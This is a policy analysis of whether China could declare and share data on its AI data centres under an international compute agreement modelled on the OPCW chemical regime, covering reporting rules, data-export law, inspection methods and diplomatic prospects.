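| Automated monitoring | MIIT; ministry notice | Provinces and key companies | Computing resources | Automatically | Data-quality checks; no known penalty | Official order, legal force unclear |
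| Xiamen platform | City platform; no law stated | Computing centres that connect | Chip models, customers, hourly use | Daily | No penalty stated | Unclear |
| Shanghai partnership | City data bureau and telecom regulator; public invitation | Suppliers that join | Type and scale of resources | Not stated | No penalty stated | Voluntary, then a condition of connection |
| Jiangxi subsidy | Province; subsidy rules | Users of rented computing power | Actual spending | With each claim | Payment based on actual cost | Condition of subsidy |
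| Foreign chip purchases | Officials; no published basis | Some large buyers | Reasons for buying | On request | Unknown | Unclear |

### One data centre from planning to operation

Suppose a private cloud company wants to build an AI data centre in Shanghai with 4,000 standard racks, or 10 megawatts for its computing equipment. If each eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts, the site can power about 8,000 chips. At 1,000 TFLOPS each, they would provide 8 million TFLOPS.

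1. Before construction, the company has to fit the city's plans for large data centres and pass the energy review. The government learns the location and the expected electricity use.
2. The company needs a telecom licence before it can sell data centre services.
3. If the agencies repeat the 2025 survey, the company reports its planned computing power while the site is still on paper. After it installs the equipment, it reports 8,000 chips and the share that are Chinese.
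4. The site is well above 100 racks, so in MIIT's next rack survey the company would register it on the China Computing Platform.
5. By 28 February each year, the company adds the site's 8 million TFLOPS to its total in the statistical return, provided that it meets the revenue and research thresholds.
6. If MIIT treats the company as a key one, or if it becomes a Shanghai computing partner, its systems send data to the monitoring platform.
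7. The site is above 800 racks, so it comes within the city's energy inspections. The company reports on its own efficiency first, and officials may then visit.

After all this, officials would know where the site is, who owns it, how much electricity it uses and roughly how much computing power it has. They would know much less about how the company uses it.

**Chip type.** The 2025 survey notice calls for the number of chips and the Chinese share, but does not mention chip models. Officials could divide 8 million TFLOPS by 8,000 chips and get an average of 1,000 TFLOPS per chip, but a mix of much faster and much slower chips could produce the same average. On a platform like Xiamen's, they would see the model of every card.

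None of the national surveys or returns described here clearly requires a list of customers. In Xiamen, the platform would receive customers' names and contracts, but a customer could resell rented chip time to someone whose name might not appear.

**Training runs.** No duty in the table requires a company to report that it is training a particular model. Officials could find signs of training in the Xiamen data. If one customer kept thousands of chips about 90 per cent busy day and night for six weeks, it would probably be training a model, because chatbot use usually falls overnight. But a large scientific simulation could look similar, and the data would not identify the model. The platform's 13 codes for a contract's purpose include transport, finance and farming, but not AI training.

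The company could also put false figures into any of these systems. An energy inspection might reveal that a site used twice the power its reported chips needed, but would be less likely to reveal that the company had swapped one chip for a faster one with similar power use.

### Whether the data could go abroad

The Statistics Law is the clearest obstacle to sharing these figures with a foreign government or an international body. Article 28 forbids anyone to pass on survey data that identify a particular company. The National Data Administration can still publish totals. It put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS, so the imaginary Shanghai site would account for about 0.5 per cent of the total. The government would probably have to amend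 the Statistics Law, or collect the figures again under a different law, to declare that site individually.

Shanghai's notice for the 2025 computing survey forbids companies to leak or sell survey data to any organisation or person. Read literally, this could stop an operator from giving even its own answers to a foreign inspector. But the ban can't sensibly cover every fact in the survey, since GDS, which has shares listed in the United States, regularly tells investors how much data centre space it has.

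China's Data Security Law adds stricter rules for "important data", which companies generally need a government security assessment to send abroad. The National Data Administration's survey rules define important data as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if leaked, altered or destroyed. Data that affect only one organisation do not normally count. Under that definition, one company's chip count might not be important data, but a list of every large AI site in China, with each site's chips and power supply, probably would be.

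The same law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. It is unclear whether this ban would apply to an international inspection body, which might be neither.

Separate rules on critical infrastructure would further limit some sites. Regulators designate operators whose failure could seriously harm national security or the economy, and these operators must keep important data in China unless a transfer abroad passes a security assessment. The government generally doesn't publish the designations, so outsiders can't tell how many AI data centres are covered. Officials can also classify information as a state secret, and they would have an obvious reason to do so where the military rents computing power from a commercial operator.

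None of the survey notices described here classifies chip counts as important data or state secrets, so officials would have considerable room to decide what could leave the country. The data security and secrecy laws mainly prevent companies from sharing data without permission, and they let the government approve transfers. A compute operator could therefore safely answer a foreign request only with the government's approval.

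## Whether the chemical record carries over to computing

China's chemical record can support an argument about AI data centres that runs as follows:

1. China makes chemical companies file data with the government, whoever owns them, and has collected thousands of filings.
2. It lets foreign inspectors into the plants to check the data.
3. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which runs this system, also has powers over data centres.
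4. China could therefore make compute operators declare what they have, and share the declarations with other countries.

An international agreement would need China to collect the data and share them with other countries, and those countries to be able to verify them. The chemical record is strong evidence that China can collect data from companies, but much weaker evidence that it would share data about AI or that anyone could verify them.

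### Testing the premises

State, private and foreign-owned chemical plants in China all report, so the premise about filings is sound. But China declares only about 1,450 sites a year, so "thousands" is accurate only for several years of filings combined. Most of these companies also had little to lose by reporting. A compute operator might have foreign chips that it bought in breach of American export controls, and might fear that the US government would obtain a list of them and identify its suppliers. Fines high enough to make an honest manufacturer of triethanolamine report may be too low to make that operator do so.

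China has also admitted inspectors, but under a treaty it had already ratified and written into its own law. The inspections are therefore good evidence that China allows industry inspections it has agreed to, but they show little about whether it would agree to new ones in another field.

The premise about MIIT is only partly true, because MIIT shares its powers over data centres with the state planning agency and the National Data Administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the planned US-China dialogue on AI, suggests that limited bureaucratic capacity may hold the talks back sooner than mistrust does, because many agencies have overlapping mandates. China dealt with a similar problem in chemicals by setting up an inter-ministerial joint meeting, and could do the same for computing.

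Officials already asked data centres for their chip counts in 2025, so the chemical record adds little to the case that China can collect the data. It is more useful as evidence of how long good reporting takes. China issued its decree in 1995, but published its catalogue of organic chemicals only in 2019 and its detailed filing specification in 2025. The government could probably get a first set of chip figures within weeks, but it could take years to get figures that different companies had calculated in the same way.

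### Chemical plants and data centres compared

| | Chemical plants | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and threshold | Tonnes a year, with thresholds in the treaty | Chips, operations per second or megawatts, with no agreed threshold |
| Sites in China | About 1,450 declared in 2023 | 633 large data centres in 2023, of which probably few had large AI clusters |
| Visibility from outside | Buildings are visible, but their products usually are not | Power and cooling equipment is visible at large sites, but the computing is not |
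| Speed of change | New plants take years | Capacity can double in months, and its use can change in minutes |
| Permits | Production permit for many chemicals | Energy review for large projects, and a telecom licence for sellers |
| Trade secrets | Production methods and customers | Models, code, training data and customers |
| Military use | The treaty bans chemical weapons | Lawful, sometimes on the same chips as civilian work |
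| Moving the activity | Requires another suitable plant | Requires only access to chips elsewhere |

A chip count is a poor unit by itself because some AI chips are many times faster than others. Analysts often convert chips into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The H100 can do about 2,000 trillion of these operations per second, so a chip rated at 1,000 trillion counts as about half an H100. Chinese chemical filings use a similar conversion for products of different concentrations. The conversion is less exact for chips because memory and the connections between chips also affect how fast a cluster can train a model.

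Any computing threshold would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A limit that covered only the most powerful models in one year could miss models just as powerful a few years later. By contrast, a tonne of a nerve-agent precursor makes as much nerve agent now as it did in 1997, and treaty members first changed the Schedules in 2019.

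The number of sites is a smaller problem. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, plus 14 national supercomputing centres. If 60 sites had enough AI chips to be declared, the chemical treaty's formula of three inspections plus 5 per cent of sites would give China at most six visits a year, and each site would wait about ten years. That is much shorter than the wait for most Chinese chemical plants, but still far too long for computing. With 20 visits a year, inspectors could reach each site every three years.

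Computing work is much easier to move than chemical production. A company that wanted to keep a training run out of China's declaration could rent chips in another country, or split the run between several sites, each below the threshold. The chemical treaty adds up a site's output of unscheduled organic chemicals across all its plants. A computing agreement would have to add up one customer's work across sites and companies, and would need the cooperation of other countries with large data centres.

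### What outsiders can see at Horinger

Outsiders can already estimate much of what a declaration for a large data centre would contain. *Huawei Horinger*, a page by the research group Epoch AI updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that a Huawei site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It also names the chips' owner and their likely models, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

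Epoch AI worked this out from satellite images, company disclosures, chip supply and a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support. The researchers judged that a building was operating partly from coloured streaks in the images that showed its cooling fans turning. They also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and noted cars parked outside.

The estimate depends on some uncertain assumptions. For example, Epoch AI assumes that the buildings are about 76 per cent full, which is the reported rate for racks in the surrounding district. If the true figure were 60 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 64,000 H100-equivalents. An official declaration could state the actual occupancy rate, and inspectors could check it by walking through the buildings.

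The site's growth also shows why a yearly declaration would be too slow:

| Date in 2026 | Estimated capacity in H100-equivalents | Estimated power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| 12 May | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| 18 August | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| 22 December (forecast) | 104,000 | 216 MW |

Under the chemical treaty's timetable, China would have declared the site's 2025 capacity by 31 March 2026, with the next update on past activities due a year later. The declared figure of 19,000 would have been wrong by a factor of more than four before the end of August. Forecasts would help, as they do for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, but an agreement on computing would probably also need a notice each time an operator opened a new building.

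*Huawei Horinger* somewhat strengthens the case for declaring large sites, because China would reveal less by declaring them than it might seem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, similarly says that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. Satellite images are less useful for finding a few thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building, and they can't show what the chips at any site are computing.

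### A declaration for one data centre

Consider again the imaginary Shanghai data centre with 8,000 chips. Suppose an agreement required its operator to declare the site's equipment and any training run that used more than 10^25 operations. If each chip can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the declaration and its checks might look like this:

| Entry | Declared | What an inspector could confirm on site | What would need other evidence |
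|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A private cloud company | Licence, ownership records and staff | Who ultimately uses the rented chips |
| Power | 10 MW for computing equipment | Transformers, meters and electricity bills | Which work used the power |
| Chips | 8,000, in 1,000 servers | Number of servers, and labels on a sample of chips | Whether the chips match their labels |
| Capacity | About 4,000 H100-equivalents | Chip count multiplied by rated speed | The chips' real speed |
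| Use | Chatbots and small training jobs, with no run above the threshold | Contracts, job records and staff interviews | Whether the records are complete and true |

Inspectors could check the equipment fairly well in the 24 hours that the OPCW normally spends at an OCPF. They could count every server and open a random sample. Suppose the operator had put faster, undeclared chips in 50 of the 1,000 servers. If inspectors opened 60 servers at random and could recognise the faster chips, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the altered servers.

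Extra servers would be harder to hide in the electricity records. Another 2,000 chips would add about 2.5 megawatts, raising the site's power draw a quarter above what it declared. But the operator could put them in a different building, and inspectors who visited only the declared site would not see them.

Checking how the operator used the chips is much harder. At a chemical plant, inspectors can draw up a mass balance because production uses up raw materials. Training a model does not use up a chip. Inspectors would have to account for the chips' time instead, for example:

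| Use during the year | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Running chatbots for customers | 50 million |
| Small training jobs | 8 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 5 million |
| Unexplained | 7 million |
| **Total available (8,000 chips for 8,760 hours)** | **70 million** |

The unexplained tenth is enough for a serious violation. A training run using the whole site at 40 per cent of its rated speed would reach 10^25 operations in about 36 days and use about 7 million chip-hours. The run could also start and finish between two yearly inspections.

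A dishonest operator would record those 7 million hours as chatbot work, so the total would still add up. An inspector who looked at the servers afterwards would see the same machines in either case. A chemist can test a sample from a reactor for traces of a nerve agent, but there is no comparable test for whether a chip was used to train a forbidden model.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several technical ways to check the records:

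- Security features inside the chips could record what the chips ran.
- Devices attached to the network could copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare them with the declared work.
- Power meters and other sensors could measure how much work the site did. A separate, trusted computer would then repeat samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

In the Shanghai case, the third method could expose false chatbot records if the recorded work could not be reproduced or did not fit the power readings. But the methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could probably get around the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

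They also propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which governments could start using sooner. How well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A whistleblower in China would also face serious risk if the government itself had ordered the concealment.

### What researchers take from the OPCW

Researchers who like the OPCW model mostly want to copy its general structure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the system of Schedules, on-site inspections and challenge inspections as useful lessons. It cites Ramiah and colleagues, who argue that controlling precursors is a strong analogy for controlling computing power. A government can track AI chips as it tracks precursors, by following them from the manufacturer to the buyer. The analogy is weaker after the sale, because a precursor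 is used up in making a weapon, while the same chip can train one model after another.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a version of the OPCW system for computing. Cloud companies would keep usage logs linked to customers' verified identities, inspectors would audit major data centres, and governments could request challenge inspections of sites they suspected of exceeding a limit. Chips would also report on their own use. The proposal would therefore involve much more technical monitoring than the OPCW uses at an ordinary chemical plant.

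*Toward a Global Regime* also argues that the OPCW's combination of methods makes it difficult to keep a chemical weapons programme secret. Syria's undeclared chemicals are a reason to doubt that. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and governments might be just as reluctant to request one under an AI agreement, so it would be risky to build the agreement around that procedure.

*An International Agreement* cites two precedents from the chemical treaty. Members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them, and American law and regulations of the late 1990s applied the treaty to companies. The second precedent is closer to the AI case, because an agreement would leave most data centres running and ask their operators to keep reporting. It is easier to verify that a weapons factory has been destroyed than that a working factory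 never misuses its equipment.

The draft treaty goes further than the OPCW system by moving nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. Any large group of chips outside those facilities would itself be a violation, and inspectors could look for one. This would partly solve the problem of undeclared sites, but China and the United States would have to accept far more control over their companies than either has accepted over its chemical industry.

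Others focus more on what declarations would miss. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, checking declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones. Routine OPCW inspections check declared chemical activity reasonably well but do little to rule out undeclared activity. The same weakness would matter more in computing if a single hidden cluster could train a model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

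In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a similar case, an agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a set size. He argues that better monitoring could make agreement harder. To judge whether a run was below that size, monitors might ask about the number of chips, the connections between them, network traffic and the training itself. They could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its military.

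A government with this fear would restrict access. The other side would then be less certain and ask for more access. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that show clearly whether a country is complying, reveal as little else as possible, and let the inspected country check what they collected. He doesn't think anyone has proven that such a system would work against a hostile state.

OPCW managed access lets a site protect confidential information while inspectors check what they came to verify. An AI company could similarly let inspectors count its servers without seeing its code, but it couldn't easily hide its training work from inspectors whose job was to check that work.

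Some proposals therefore limit what inspectors do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. This would protect trade secrets, but it assumes that reliable monitoring equipment already exists. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue instead that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for immature technology. That could make an agreement possible sooner, but it would expose more secrets.

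Governments also have to make a political decision about how much certainty is enough. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement might likewise begin with what governments can check, such as the number of chips at large sites, and leave training runs for later.

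The OPCW model is probably good enough for a register of large data centres and their equipment, but it is inadequate for limits on training unless governments add technical monitoring that is not yet ready.

### Whether China would share its data

China had good reasons to open its chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a weapon that China says it does not want, and all members accept the same duties. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so Chinese companies benefit from their government's membership. In return for its declarations, China gets a system that also checks its rivals.

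None of this yet applies to computing. China wants more AI computing power, and the United States is trying to limit how much it gets. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by the US-based Council on Foreign Relations, exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. A site-by-site declaration would show Washington how well its export controls were working and might reveal which sites had smuggled chips.

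American supporters of the controls want this kind of information. ChinaTalk argues that the United States can't know how China is using or abusing its computing power without better data on customers, and needs that data to enforce its existing policies. Chinese officials would have to assume that the United States might use a declaration to enforce those policies too. The chemical treaty creates less of this problem, because a Chinese plant's declaration of its triethanolamine doesn't usually help another government cut off the plant's supplies.

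China might still gain from a reciprocal exchange. Daley points out that a country that is behind may welcome warning of its rival's progress, while the leader has less reason to give it. If China believes it is behind in computing power, it could learn more from American declarations than it revealed in its own, and the main obstacle might then be the US government.

Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for international rules on AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a research institute that supports strict international limits on AI, collects many of their statements. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. In 2023 China's Foreign Ministry supported discussions on creating an international AI institution within the United Nations framework.

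These statements are sincere enough to take seriously, and they weaken the argument that China rejects international oversight in principle. But MIRI collected them to show that China is willing to cooperate, and none of the statements in the memo offers to declare data centres or admit foreign inspectors. Monitoring could also mean monitoring by each country's own government, which China already does.

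The same gap appeared at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed systems that would let states verify one another's commitments on AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with the United Nations in the leading role, and criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of his speech does not mention verification or inspections.

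Fu also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that China is staffing the organization from its own ministries. China might be more comfortable sending declarations there than to a body in Europe or America. Other governments would be less likely to trust the organization's findings about China unless it had independent inspectors, as the OPCW does.

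China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, Google and Meta did not sign either. She counted six countries among the signatories, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, including Japan and the United Kingdom. The declaration covers testing, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, and mentions verification as a priority, but does not ask anyone to declare computing capacity. China's absence is weak evidence about how it would respond to a proposal for compute declarations, though it fits China's preference for talks within the United Nations.

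Direct talks with the United States have moved faster. The two governments agreed to an AI dialogue in May 2026, after what AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* calls a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. In September they agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods at a dialogue in Shenzhen.

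Sharing a testing method doesn't require either country to reveal how many chips it has. The United States also left chip export controls out of its September proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The omission probably made the talks easier, but the controls are one of China's main reasons not to disclose its chips. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation and expects little more than regular contact between technical experts.

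Chinese experts also see verification as a problem. Jin, a Chinese analyst cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, argues that military AI involves such sensitive secrets that international rules would be extremely difficult to verify. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, writes that verification problems and a lack of trust complicate talks on AI and nuclear weapons. These comments concern military systems, but a commercial data centre that also served the military would raise the same concerns.

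The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* describes China's long-held secrecy about its nuclear arsenal as part of a defensive strategy. But China has let inspectors into hundreds of chemical plants. Its openness therefore seems to depend on what it thinks it would lose. If Chinese leaders regard computing power as a strategic asset in a contest with the United States, they will probably treat it more like nuclear weapons than like industrial chemicals.

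A limited exchange would test this without revealing much. The United States and China could each declare the location, operator and power supply of their largest AI data centres, which satellites can already observe, and leave out chip models and customers at first. According to Tsinghua CISS, Chinese and American experts already discuss confidence-building measures in unofficial talks. They could work out the form of the declarations there before either government commits.
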